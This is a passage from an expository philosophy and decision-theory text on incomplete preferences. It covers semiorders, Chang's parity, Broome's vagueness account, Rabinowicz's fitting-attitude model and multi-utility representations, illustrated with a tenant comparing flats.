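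Someone who would rather give up completeness therefore needs independent reasons for keeping transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one from Donald Davidson, who compared preference with length. Measuring length with numbers requires "longer than" to be transitive, and Davidson thought that violating transitivity similarly undermines what it means to prefer one thing to another. Another well-known argument is that a trader could drain money from someone with cyclic preferences by selling her one exchange after another. Raleigh points out that such arguments for transitivity assume completeness, so they cannot help us choose between completeness and transitivity.

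There are also independent reasons to doubt transitivity. In Warren Quinn's 1990 example, a man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each slightly more painful than the one before. Every week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never move back. The extra pain from a single step is negligible, so he takes the money each time. At the highest settings, he would gladly give up his fortune to return to 0. His preferences form a cycle, although each is easy to understand.

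The arguments about completeness are also inconclusive. Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl argue that the way comparative words work makes preferences complete, whereas John Broome thinks the linguistic evidence supports only transitivity. Raleigh has a weak intuition that transitivity is more central to rational choice than completeness, which fits Aumann's suspicion of completeness. However, Raleigh does not think the small-improvement argument supports this intuition.

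Raleigh is right about the logic, but the two sides agree on more than his presentation suggests. The judgements ¬(A+ ≻ B), ¬(B ≻ A) and A+ ≻ A contradict negative transitivity, whether or not we assume completeness or the transitivity of weak preference. Someone who keeps completeness can call A and B equally good only in the sense that she prefers neither. If her strict preferences are transitive, she must also call A+ and B equally good, because preferring B to A+ would mean preferring B to A. B would then be exactly as good as both A+ and A, even though she prefers A+ to A. Whichever axiom we reject, we cannot assign each flat a number so that she always prefers the flat with the higher number.

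We know the tenant's rule, so we can tell that completeness is the axiom that fails in her case. The objection matters when we know only someone's strict preferences and not how she arrived at them.

### Being unsure about the improved option

One can also resist the argument by rejecting the judgement that A+ is not better than B. Donald Regan, a legal philosopher, argued in 1989 that a fully rational person would never be justified in making such a judgement together with the other two. On his view, she should say only that she is uncertain how the options compare, and there may be a complete ranking that she has not discovered.

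Because of neg-raising, listeners may take "I don't think the improved legal career is better" to mean "I think it isn't better" when the speaker is only unsure. The argument about which option is better needs the stronger claim, that the improved career isn't better. When a philosopher asks for readers' intuitions, some who say that A+ doesn't seem better than B may also only be unsure.

The objection is weaker when the argument concerns preferences. If the person has no preference for A+ over B, then ¬(A+ ≻ B) is true, even if her reason is that she cannot tell which is better. Uncertainty does not always remove a preference, though. Suppose she thinks A is equally likely to be 4 points better or 4 points worse than B, so the average difference is zero. If A+ is 1 point better than A, it is either 5 points better or 3 points worse than B, an average advantage of 1 point. Someone who assigned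 these odds and decided by averages would prefer A+ to B. If she has no preference, she must be unable to assign such odds or unwilling to decide by averages.

The tenant already knows every score for the flats, and she knows that her rule has no rate of exchange between quiet and closeness. More facts about careers might help Raz's lawyer, but the tenant would need a different rule to compare the flats.

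### Differences too small to notice

A person with complete preferences could make all three judgements if she failed to notice small differences. Luce (1956) studied preferences of this kind in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. Utility theory usually assumes that indifference is transitive, which lets economists sort options into classes of equally good items and draw indifference curves. But transitivity requires people to discriminate perfectly between levels of utility, which they cannot do.

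The series of 1,000 cups of coffee described earlier is a variant of one that Luce used. Suzuki's *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (2010) quotes the original, which has 401 cups, numbered 0 to 400. Cup 0 contains one cube of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so cup 400 contains five cubes.

Psychologists call the smallest difference that someone can detect a just-noticeable difference. They usually define it statistically, because people detect a small difference on some trials and miss it on others. Luce wanted a version without statistics, which he called a semiorder. In the simplest form, each option X has a value u(X), and the person prefers X to Y exactly when X's value is higher by more than a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 1, this means:

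X ≻ Y if and only if u(X) > u(Y) + 1.

Suppose the drinker notices a difference only when it exceeds half a cube, or 50 steps in the series. She prefers less sugar, so if we measure value in units of this threshold and set cup 60 at 0, cup 30 has a value of 0.6 and cup 0 a value of 1.2.

| Pair | Difference in value | Her preference |
|---|---|---|
| cup 0 and cup 30 | 0.6 | neither |
| cup 30 and cup 60 | 0.6 | neither |
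| cup 0 and cup 60 | 1.2 | cup 0 |

Negative transitivity fails because she prefers cup 0 to cup 60 but has no preference between cup 30 and either of them. A+, A and B form the same pattern. A threshold can reproduce all the tenant's strict preferences. If D has a value of −2, A and C have 0, B has 0.6 and A+ has 1.2, and the tenant prefers one flat to another exactly when its value is more than 1 higher, then she prefers every other flat to D, prefers A+ to A and C, and has no other strict preferences. So we can't tell from her strict preferences among the five flats whether she lacks a way of comparing A with B or has one that misses small differences.

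A fixed threshold can be used even if the just-noticeable difference varies with the size of the stimulus. *Weber's law* (1834) suggests that the two are proportional, so a drinker would need a larger change to notice extra sugar in a sweeter cup. Using the logarithm of the amount of sugar makes the threshold constant, because multiplying an amount by the same factor always adds the same number to its logarithm. As *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* observes, the standard model of choice is an idealisation in which the just-noticeable difference is zero. Thresholds also make utility numbers more informative. Without a threshold, cups valued at 0, 0.6 and 1.2 could instead be valued at 0, 5 and 100, since only the order matters. With a threshold of 1, the original values imply that she can tell only the first and third cups apart, while the new values would wrongly imply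 that she can tell all three apart.

Strict preference remains transitive in a semiorder, because if X is more than 1 above Y and Y is more than 1 above Z, then X is more than 1 above Z. Only indifference stops being transitive. Suzuki defines indifference as preferring neither option, as Halldén did in Theory B, so completeness again holds by definition.

Unnoticed differences can still cause cycles when a choice involves several scales. George Schumm's 1987 example has three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a blue and a green ball. We can build it using the values in the coffee example, again with a threshold of 1 for each colour.

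| Box | Red | Green | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

A buyer compares three boxes, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Between boxes 1 and 2 she notices only that box 1 has the nicer red ball, so she prefers box 1. Between boxes 2 and 3 she notices only the difference in the green balls and prefers box 2, and between boxes 3 and 1 she notices only the difference in the blue balls and prefers box 3. Her strict preferences form a cycle although the three boxes have the same total value. Intransitive indifference is fairly harmless on a single scale, but it can make strict preference intransitive when someone compares options scale by scale.

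### Telling a threshold from a missing comparison

To find out whether a threshold can explain someone's preferences, we need to know which patterns it forbids. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes answered this in 1958. In their definition, which Suzuki reproduces, a strict preference relation is a semiorder if it meets three conditions for all options W, X, Y and Z:

- Irreflexivity: X ≻ X never holds.
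- Intervality: if W ≻ X and Y ≻ Z, then W ≻ Z or Y ≻ X.
- Semitransitivity: if W ≻ X and X ≻ Y, then W ≻ Z or Z ≻ Y.

They proved that a relation on a finite set meets these conditions exactly when we can give the options values that reproduce it with a fixed positive threshold.

Semitransitivity provides a simple test. If we add a flat A++ with scores of (10, 3), the tenant prefers A++ to A+ and A+ to A. B, with scores of (3, 8), is closer to work but noisier than all three, so she doesn't rank it against any of them. Semitransitivity requires A++ ≻ B or B ≻ A, but neither holds.

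A threshold of 1 cannot explain her preferences. If it did, A+ would have to be more than 1 above A, and A++ more than 1 above A+, so A++ would be more than 2 above A. Since she does not prefer B to A, B can be at most 1 above A, and so must be more than 1 below A++. She would then have to prefer A++ to B, but she does not.

A single improvement is not enough for this test, because a threshold can explain why B is unranked against both A and A+. It cannot explain why B remains unranked after two successive improvements, each clear enough to produce a strict preference. Under the tenant's rule, further improvements in quiet, to (11, 3) or (12, 3) for example, would still leave the flat unranked against B, whereas in a semiorder B would soon rank below it.

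The test with three versions of A can fail if her impression of B is much less precise than her impressions of the three versions. Suppose she values A, A+ and A++ at exactly 0, 1 and 2, but can place B only somewhere between −1 and 3. If she prefers one flat to another only when its whole range lies above the other's, she will rank the three versions of A but won't rank B against any of them, even though she values all four flats on a single scale.

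Intervality closes this loophole. If we add a flat B+ with scores of (3, 9), the tenant prefers it to B, just as she prefers A+ to A. But she doesn't rank A or A+ against B or B+. Given those two preferences, intervality requires A+ ≻ B or B+ ≻ A, so her preferences violate it.

Ranges of different widths cannot produce this result. If she prefers B+ to B, the bottom of B+'s range is above the top of B's. If she does not prefer A+ to B, the bottom of A+'s range is no higher than the top of B's, so it is below the bottom of B+'s. But she also prefers A+ to A and does not prefer B+ to A, so by the same reasoning the bottom of B+'s range is below the bottom of A+'s, which is a contradiction.

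Neither test can detect a rate of exchange that a tenant has but does not know. Imagine a second tenant whose ranking depends on a weighted total of quiet and closeness. The weights are definite, but she knows only that both are positive, and she states only the preferences that would hold for any positive weights. She will say that A+ is better than A and B+ is better than B, but she will rank neither A nor A+ against B or B+. Her answers about these flats will match those of the first tenant, who has no rate of exchange. To tell the two tenants apart, we need to know why they leave the flats unranked.

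## Why two options might be incomparable

The two tenants' preferences are incomplete in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts incomplete preferences into three kinds, by how many ways there are to complete them.

Incompleteness is uniquely resolvable if there is exactly one way to resolve it, usually because the person has a complete ranking that she has not yet worked out. The tenant who does not know her own weights is an example. It is multiply resolvable if there are several ways to resolve it and nothing yet determines which she will end up with. For example, a tenant might make up her mind by spending a month near her office, and come to value closeness more if the month were January than June. Incompleteness is irresolvable if the options have advantages that she cannot measure on a common scale. Someone may be unable to say whether she would prefer the death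 of a friend or of two acquaintances, or whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

Even if the tenant's incompleteness is irresolvable, she could complete her ranking without contradicting the preferences she already has. She could put B in any of five places above D: below A, level with A, between A and A+, level with A+, or above A+. But she would then have no basis for picking any of the five.

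### Preferring a flat and its being better

The tenant's rule makes it true that she does not prefer A to B, but A might still be better than B. She might prefer the worse of two flats, or have no preference although one is better. Most philosophers who write about incomparability are interested in the claim that A is not better than B, which is about the flats rather than her preferences. They disagree about what would make it true and whether it is true at all.

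To call one thing better than another, we have to say in what respect. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, calls this respect the covering consideration. Chang does not count a pair as incomparable when the covering consideration does not apply, as when someone asks whether the number four is tastier than fried eggs. Here, the covering consideration for the flats is how good a home each would be for this tenant.

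### A ranking that nobody has found

If Regan is right that hard comparisons may have an undiscovered ranking, someone who says "A is not better than B" because neither flat seems better may be wrong.

"Better" would then work like "longer". If two things have lengths, either one is longer or they are equally long, whether or not anyone has measured them. Choices between careers or homes also depend on many facts that nobody knows in advance, and even a careful judgement about them has a margin of error.

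Chang replies with cases in which the person is the authority on the answer. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds that neither tastes better to her, even after adding whipped cream clearly improves the pie. By the small-improvement argument, the original desserts were not equally tasty to her either, and she has all the information she needs to judge how they taste to her.

Chang argues that when nobody has such authority over a choice, we need only be certain enough to act. Someone on her way to work can be practically certain that she turned off the kitchen lights, though she would need much more confidence that she had not left her baby in the car. Chang thinks a person can likewise be practically certain that neither of two careers is better and that they are not equally good.

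The dessert case is convincing because the taster can try everything that matters to the comparison. The argument is weaker for careers, since nobody can try two whole careers before choosing. Ignorance probably explains some hard choices, but not those where the person already knows all the facts that matter to her.

### No ranking to find

Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, trace the present debate to Joseph Raz's work in 1986. Raz called two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. If A and B are incommensurable in this sense, "A is not better than B" and "B is not better than A" are both true because there is no ranking of them to discover.

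Raz used "incommensurable" and "incomparable" for the same thing. Chang calls options incommensurable when no common unit measures their value, which is a weaker claim than saying they are incomparable. No common unit measures how much a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement each add to a person's well-being, but the achievement clearly adds more. Likewise, we can rank A above D without a common unit for quiet and closeness, because D scores lower on both. The lack of a common unit is therefore not enough to make A and B incomparable.

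In one of his arguments, Raz held that a marriage consists partly in the belief that time with one's spouse is not exchangeable for money, so that someone who started comparing the two would damage the marriage. But a person may refuse to sell an evening with her husband because she ranks it above any sum of money, which is a comparison. The argument also has little bearing on quiet and closeness, which tenants often trade against each other.

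Suppose that a pear and a banana are incomparable and that someone wants the pear. Raz held that this desire does not count when we compare the two fruits, but that it still makes choosing the pear rational. Chang objects that if the desire bears on which fruit to choose, it should have counted in the comparison, and the pear would have been better. If it does not, appealing to it changes the question. She concludes that people can only "plump" for one of two incomparable options, without reasons to guide them. Since people do choose careers and homes rationally, she infers that these options are comparable.

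Raz's defenders can reply that a choice is rational as long as no alternative is better. Chang thinks this confuses a verdict that neither option is worse with the lack of any verdict. Even if she is right about choice, neither of two incomparable flats is better than the other.

### A fourth way to be comparable

Chang holds that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par", and argues for this fourth relation in *The possibility of parity* (2002).

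Chang's main argument, as Andersson and Herlitz summarise it, starts with a novelist and a poet who are not equally good, though neither is better. If we make the novelist worse in small steps, each in a single respect, the poet will eventually be clearly better, so the two will then be comparable. Chang holds that a small change in one respect cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. If so, we can reverse the steps without losing comparability, and the original novelist is comparable with the poet too. Since none of the three familiar relations (better, worse and equally good) holds between them, there must be a fourth.

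This principle fails for preferences that follow a dominance rule, such as the tenant's. Suppose A's score for quiet falls one point at a time, from (8,3) to (3,3). The tenant then likes A less than B, which scores (3,8). If A's score for quiet now rises by one point, to (4,3), A is quieter than B and she can no longer rank the two. A one-point change in one respect has made a comparable pair incomparable. The principle may still hold for value.

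Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with", which would make it like the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but if we keep removing grains, there is eventually no heap. Similarly, each of Chang's steps could look harmless even if comparability disappeared along the way. Chang had argued that "is comparable with" is not vague, but Elson thinks this defence fails.

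Chang also explains parity in terms of the difference in value between two options. If A is better than B, the difference is greater than zero and favours A. If they are equally good, the difference is zero and favours neither. If they are on a par, the difference is greater than zero but still favours neither. If they are incomparable, there is no difference at all, not even a zero one. Ordinary numbers cannot represent parity, because every number other than zero is positive or negative. Chang accepts this and argues that value, unlike weight, has qualities as well as quantities, so two desserts can be similarly tasty but in very different ways.

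If "incomparable" means only that neither option is at least as good as the other, options on a par are incomparable. Chang and Raz therefore agree that, for such a pair, "A is not better than B" is true and "B is better than A" is false. They disagree about whether some positive relation holds between the options.

### Neither true nor false

The British philosopher John Broome denies that "neither is better" is true of incomparable options. *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (Broome 2022) compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. Colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange, colours near the purple end are definitely not, and some in between are borderline cases. Broome thinks that "better" is vague in the same way, and that incomparability is nothing more than this vagueness.

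He uses supervaluation, a theory of vagueness in which a sharpening is a way of making a vague term exact. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. Suppose each sharpening of "better home" gives quiet a different exact weight against closeness. A is better than B if quiet counts for more, B is better if closeness does, and they are equally good if both count the same. "A is better than B" is then neither true nor false, and neither is "A is not better than B".

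On this view, the step from denial to reversal fails for a different reason than on Raz's account. Every sharpening gives a complete ranking, so it is definitely true that at least one of A and B is at least as good as the other, although there is no true answer to which. It is also definitely true that if A is not at least as good as B, then B is better. But we cannot conclude from this rule that B is better, because "A is not at least as good as B" is not true. On Raz's account, that denial is true, but the rule is false.

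Broome calls incomparability "hard" if it is definitely the case that neither option is better and that they are not equally good, which is what both Raz and Chang describe. He calls it "soft" if the comparison is only vague. In the late 1990s he argued against hard incomparability from what he called the collapsing principle:

If it is false that Y is better than X, but not false that X is better than Y, then it is true that X is better than Y.

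The principle is plausible because we can rule out that Y is better than X but not that X is better than Y, so X seems to be ahead.

Elson considers how one philosophy job compares with a range of banking jobs. Suppose the worst banking jobs are worse than the philosophy job, the best are better, and those in between form a zone of hard incomparability. The zone's upper boundary is presumably vague, since no exact point separates the banking jobs that are better from those that are not. For a banking job on this boundary, it is false that the philosophy job is better, but neither true nor false that the banking job is better. By the collapsing principle, it is then true that the banking job is better, so it is not on the boundary. The same reasoning applies to every job on the boundary, so a zone of hard incomparability cannot have vague boundaries. Because "better" is clearly vague, Broome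 concluded that there is no such zone.

Elson (2013) replied that the collapsing principle is either false or empty. It is empty if, as some philosophers believe, every vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can locate, because any comparison that isn't false is then true. To show that the principle is otherwise false, Elson used his own taste in holidays. He prefers large countries to others, but has no preference within either group. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case.

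It is false that Ireland is a better destination than France, but it is not false that France is better than Ireland, because France is large on some sharpenings. By the collapsing principle, it is therefore true that France is better than Ireland. This requires France to be large on every sharpening, although it is a borderline case. Comparing France with China in the same way implies that France is definitely not large, which contradicts the first result.

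Broome now concedes that the principle is not true in every case, but thinks Elson's preference is contrived. He also points out that the example involves no hard incomparability, since on every sharpening France is either better than Ireland or equally good. Erik Carlson noticed that a weaker principle, whose conclusion is only that X is better than Y or equally good, avoids the counterexample and still rules out hard incomparability. Herlitz and Andersson (2018), in *A more plausible collapsing principle*, find this weaker principle at least as intuitive as the original, but Broome sees no independent reason to accept it. The collapsing argument therefore no longer settles the question.

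Broome now relies more on a puzzle about choice. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who could stay with his mother or try to join the Free French forces in Britain. Suppose the student turns down a fairly safe journey to stay, and the next day leaves by a more dangerous route. He has ended up with the dangerous journey when he could have had the safer one. If staying is incomparable with both journeys in the hard sense, he never chose the worse of two options, and it is difficult to say what he did wrong.

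On Broome's account, the student definitely did something wrong. The safe journey is better than the dangerous one, so on every sharpening either the safe journey is better than staying or staying is better than the dangerous journey. On every sharpening, then, at least one of his two choices was wrong, though not the same one on all of them.

Broome says this advantage arises because vagueness comes in degrees. A+ is better than B on every sharpening on which A is better than B, and on some others too, so there is a stronger case for ranking it above B. If the incomparability is hard, A+ and A have the same standing relative to B, although A+ is better than A.

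Chang objects that we can settle a merely vague question by stipulation. If we decide that people count as tall from 180 centimetres, and we know someone's height, no question remains about whether he is tall. But if we decided arbitrarily that quiet counts twice as much as closeness, we could still wonder which flat was really better. *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* calls what remains open a "resolutional remainder". Broome's view partly answers this objection. He holds that some choices between softly incomparable options are more permissible than others, so not every way of settling the matter is equally good. It is less clear whether this accounts for everything that seems to remain open.

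### Permission to prefer either

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz doubts that vagueness rules out other kinds of incomparability. In *Incommensurability and vagueness* (2009), he adds vagueness to a model of value that already allows several kinds of incomparability. In this model, how good something is depends on which attitudes towards it are fitting.

As Andersson and Herlitz explain the analysis, A is better than B if and only if people are rationally required to prefer A to B. The two are on a par if and only if it is permissible to prefer A and also permissible to prefer B. Which relation holds does not depend on the tenant's actual preferences. If A and B are on a par, one of her friends may prefer A and another B without either making a mistake.

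A person can have four attitudes to a pair of options: preferring A, preferring B, being indifferent, or not ranking them. Any non-empty set of these attitudes could be the permissible ones, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible value relations. A is better than B in only one of them, where preferring A is the only permissible attitude.

We can now put "not" in two different places.

| Claim | Number of the 15 relations in which it is true | Is it true if A and B are on a par? |
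|---|---|---|
| People are not required to prefer A to B. | 14 | yes |
| People are required not to prefer A to B. | 7 | no |
| People are required to prefer B to A. | 1 | no |

The first claim means that A is not better than B. The second is stronger, because it means that preferring A would be a mistake. It would be a mistake if B is better, but also if the flats are equally good and indifference is the only permissible attitude. Only the third claim means that B is better. The first two are easy to confuse in English, because we usually understand "you are not supposed to prefer A" as "you are supposed not to prefer A".

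"And" causes a similar problem. If B is on a par with both A and A+, it is permissible to prefer A to B and permissible to prefer B to A+. Everyone must prefer A+ to A. A person with all three preferences would have the cycle A ≻ B ≻ A+ ≻ A, so Rabinowicz has to say that the two permissible preferences are not permissible together.

Broome asks why cycles should be impermissible. One common answer, that they lead people into bad outcomes such as the student's, assumes what we wanted to explain. Rabinowicz's own answer is that to prefer one thing is to favour it more than another, and "more than" cannot be cyclic. Broome replies that the student must then have changed his preferences overnight, which is often reasonable. This criticism weakens Rabinowicz's solution to the puzzle about choice, but not the distinction between being free not to prefer A and being forbidden to prefer it.

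The table below applies each account to A and B as homes for the tenant. "She does not prefer A to B" is true whichever account is correct, because it depends only on her rule.

| Account | How A and B compare | "A is better than B" | "A is not better than B" | "B is better than A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | one is better or they are equal, but nobody knows which | true or false, but unknown | true or false, but unknown | true or false, but unknown |
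| Raz | there is no ranking | false | true | false |
| Chang | they are on a par | false | true | false |
| Broome | it is vague which is better | neither true nor false | neither true nor false | neither true nor false |
| Rabinowicz | preferring either is permissible | false | true | false |

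## Representing incomplete preferences with sets of rankings and utilities

Whatever explains the missing comparison between A and B, calculating with the tenant's preferences requires a representation that leaves A and B uncompared. A set of rankings or utility functions can do this, but a single list of utilities cannot.

### What one utility function loses

*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes the usual approach, in which a model gives each option X a number v(X), and X ≽ Y holds if and only if v(X) ≥ v(Y). Any such model makes the preferences complete. If A and B get different numbers, the model ranks one above the other. If they get the same number, the model implies that they are tied, and since A+ must have a higher number than A, it also implies that she prefers A+ to B.

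Aumann's theory keeps a single function u but uses it in one direction only:

if X ≻ Y, then u(X) > u(Y), and if X ∼ Y, then u(X) = u(Y).

Many functions meet this condition for the flats. Here are three.

| Flat | Quiet + closeness | Twice quiet + closeness | Quiet + twice closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 12 | 21 | 15 |
| A and C | 11 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 11 | 14 | 19 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 6 |

All three functions respect her six strict preferences and her one tie, but they rank B differently. If we saw only the left-hand column, we could not tell that A ties with C but not with B. We also couldn't tell that she prefers A+ to A but not to B, since the column assigns 12 to A+ and 11 to both A and B.

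A one-way function can show that a tenant does not prefer one flat to another, but it cannot show on its own that she does. If u(X) ≥ u(Y), she does not prefer Y to X, because if she did, Y would have the higher number. So if she takes the flat with the highest number, she does not prefer any other flat on the list.

Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, gives an even weaker definition of one-way agreement, which requires only that u(X) ≥ u(Y) whenever X ≽ Y. A function that assigns zero to every flat would satisfy this definition, so it is useful only with further conditions, such as Nau's requirement that the best outcome score higher than the worst.

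### Completions

A completion of the tenant's preferences is a total preorder that keeps all her strict preferences and ties and ranks the remaining pairs. A+, A, B and D have five completions, one for each of the five places for B mentioned earlier.

| Completion, best first | A and B | A+ and B |
|---|---|---|
| B, A+, A, D | B higher | B higher |
| B level with A+, then A, D | B higher | level |
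| A+, B, A, D | B higher | A+ higher |
| A+, then A level with B, then D | level | A+ higher |
| A+, A, B, D | A higher | A+ higher |

Three of the five have no ties and are therefore linear orders.

Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order can be extended to a linear order. Kenneth Arrow stated that every preorder likewise has a completion, and Bengt Hansson proved it in 1968. For a finite list, we can build a completion one incomparable pair at a time. If X and Y are incomparable, we put X above Y and add every comparison that transitivity then requires. This places every option P with P ≽ X above every option Q with Y ≽ Q. It could contradict an existing preference only if Q ≽ P already held for some such P and Q. But then Y ≽ Q ≽ P ≽ X, so Y ≽ X, and X and Y were not incomparable.

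If we put B above A+, then B is also above A by transitivity, and the ranking is complete. If we only put B above A, we still have to rank B against A+, so we repeat the step. For infinite sets of options, the proof needs a form of the axiom of choice.

The set of all completions describes the tenant's preferences, though no single completion does. This is because a preorder is the intersection of its completions: X ≽ Y holds if and only if X is at least as high as Y in every completion. If X ≽ Y holds, every completion keeps that comparison by definition. If it fails, at least one completion puts Y higher than X. When Y ≻ X, every completion does so, and when the two are incomparable, the step above gives us one that does.

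We don't always need the full set of rankings. The top and bottom rows of the table are enough to recover the tenant's order on these four flats. They are also the rankings she would get by comparing closeness first and by comparing quiet first.

The number of completions that rank B above A depends on which other options are on the list, so it does not measure how good B is. B is above A in three of the five completions and below it in only one, but only because including A+ creates more places above A than below it. If we bring back B+, with scores of (3, 9), the list becomes symmetrical and B is above A as often as it is below.

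### Sets of utility functions

We can replace each ranking with a utility function. Efe Ok introduced the idea for incomplete preferences in 2002, under the name of multi-utility representation. A set U of functions represents a person's preferences if

X ≽ Y if and only if u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every u in U.

The tenant's dominance rule already has this form. Its two functions are the score for quiet and the score for closeness.

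Every preorder has such a representation. For each option Z, define a function that gives 1 to every option at least as good as Z and 0 to the rest. If X ≽ Y, transitivity ensures that X gets a 1 whenever Y does. If X ≽ Y fails, the function for Y gives 1 to Y and 0 to X. For the flats, the function for A gives 1 to A+, A and C, and the function for B gives 1 to B alone, so the two functions order A and B in opposite ways. This construction may use as many functions as there are options. Özgür Evren and Ok showed in 2011 that, under certain technical conditions, we need no more functions than there are options in the largest group of mutually incomparable options. The largest such group among the flats has two members, for example A and B.

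With a set of functions, the difference between denying a preference and reversing it becomes a difference between "some" and "every".

| Statement | What must be true of the functions in U |
|---|---|
| A ≽ B | every u has u(A) ≥ u(B) |
| ¬(A ≽ B) | some u has u(B) > u(A) |
| B ≻ A | every u has u(B) ≥ u(A), and some u has u(B) > u(A) |
| A ∼ B | every u has u(A) = u(B) |
| A ∥ B | some u has u(A) > u(B), and some u has u(B) > u(A) |

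One function that puts B higher is enough to make A ≽ B false. To establish B ≻ A, we must also check that no function puts A higher. If U contains only one function, as it does for complete preferences, no other function can put A higher, so denying A ≽ B does establish B ≻ A.

Strict preference doesn't require every function to put the preferred option higher. The score for closeness, for example, puts A+ and A level.

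### A range of weights

The dominance rule is an extreme case, since no gain in quiet, however large, makes up for the loss of one point of closeness. Suppose the tenant becomes more flexible and takes a weighted average of the two scores, with weight w on quiet and 1 − w on closeness. She can say only that w is between 0.3 and 0.7, and she counts X as at least as good as Y only if X's average is at least as high as Y's for every weight in that range.

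| Flat | Average | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 3 + 6w | 4.8 | 6 | 7.2 |
| A and C | 3 + 5w | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| B | 8 − 5w | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

We only have to check the two ends of the range, because the difference between two flats' averages changes at a steady rate as w rises. Her preferences among these five flats are the same as before, but she can now rank some other pairs. For example, a flat scoring (6, 7) averages 6.7 at one end and 6.3 at the other, so she prefers it to B, although it scores a point lower on closeness.

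An analyst who wanted a single score for each flat might set w at 0.5, the middle of her range, because it seems to favour neither side. A and B then score 5.5 each and A+ scores 6, so the analyst reports that she is indifferent between A and B and prefers A+ to B. She has made neither claim. Every other weight also implies comparisons she has not made. B ranks above A+ for weights below 5/11 (about 0.45), and A+ ranks above B for higher weights. At exactly 5/11, A+ and B tie, and B ranks above A. As w rises from 0.3 to 0.7, her ranking passes through all five completions in the order of the earlier table.

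A set of functions can also contain information that the preference relation leaves out. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (Doody 2019) gives an example with three desserts, and adding a flat E = (5, 5) gives a similar one here. E averages 5 at every weight, so it is above A and below B at w = 0.3, and above B and below A at w = 0.7. She therefore cannot rank it against either. All three pairs among A, B and E are incomparable, so some completions of her preference relation put E first. But no weight puts E first, because the better of A and B always averages at least 5.5. Her preference relation alone does not show that E is never her best flat at a weight she accepts.

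We can also read the set as a group of people. If one member of a couple puts a weight of 0.3 on quiet and the other 0.7, the tenant's relation contains exactly the comparisons on which they agree. Nau's reasons for incomplete preferences include disagreement among several decision makers, limited powers of discrimination, and an analyst's partial knowledge of what someone prefers. Preferences may also be incomplete because of uncertainty about facts rather than values. If a tenant has exact weights but doesn't know how likely a tram line is to open beside B, we could represent her preferences with one utility function and a set of probabilities.

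### When the prizes depend on a coin

Rankings alone aren't enough to compare gambles. The ranking B, A+, A, D doesn't determine whether a coin toss between B and D is better than getting A for certain, because that depends on how much better B is than A and how much worse D is. The standard solution is to give each prize a utility, weight it by its probability and add up the results. For incomplete preferences, we can do this separately for each utility function in the set.

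Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that preferences over lotteries have such a representation if they satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility other than completeness and the possible prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite list does. The set of functions is also unique in a precise sense. In a 1964 correction to his earlier theory, Aumann reported that one of his theorems was false as stated, but true if a finite number of linear functions defines the order. The tenant's order meets this condition because the averages at w = 0.3 and w = 0.7 define it.

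Independence is the axiom that will matter most. It requires that X is at least as good as Y if and only if a gamble between X and any third option Z is at least as good as the same gamble with Y in place of X.

Suppose the tenant can enter one of two draws, both settled by the same toss of a fair coin.

| Draw | Heads | Tails | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | A+ | B+ | 6 at every weight |
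| Plain | B | A | 5.5 at every weight |

B+ averages 9 − 6w and A+ averages 3 + 6w, so the mean of the improved draw is 6 whatever the weights. The weights cancel in the plain draw too. Every function in her set puts the improved draw higher, so she prefers it. But it gives her A+ instead of B if the coin lands heads and B+ instead of A if it lands tails, and she does not prefer A+ to B or B+ to A.

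### Hare's boxes

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raised the problem for anyone who, like the tenant, prefers A+ to A and B+ to B but cannot rank either version of A against either version of B. In his example, which Doody retells, there are two opaque boxes, one larger than the other. One contains a voucher for a skiing holiday and the other a voucher for a beach holiday, and a coin toss decided which voucher went in which box. Someone then adds a dollar to the larger box. The chooser can't rank the two holidays, and a dollar doesn't change that. Should she take the larger box?

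Hare considered a rule called prospectism, under which she should prefer an option if every utility function consistent with her preferences gives it the higher expected utility. He cautiously accepted it. In the tenant's case, the difference between the two draws for any such function u is

½[u(A+) − u(A)] + ½[u(B+) − u(B)].

Both brackets are positive, so u ranks the improved draw higher. This holds however u ranks A against B, and the argument doesn't use weights or averages.

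Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield objected in 2014 that the unsweetened box must also be permissible, because it can do no worse however the coin landed. The principle behind this objection is sound for complete preferences, since if she does not prefer the sweetened box's prize on either side of the coin, the unsweetened box's prize must be at least as good on both. This inference is invalid when the prizes are incomparable, because she can lack a preference for one prize without finding the other at least as good. Doody makes a similar point and concludes that the support for the familiar version of the principle, which assumes complete preferences, does not carry over to this one.

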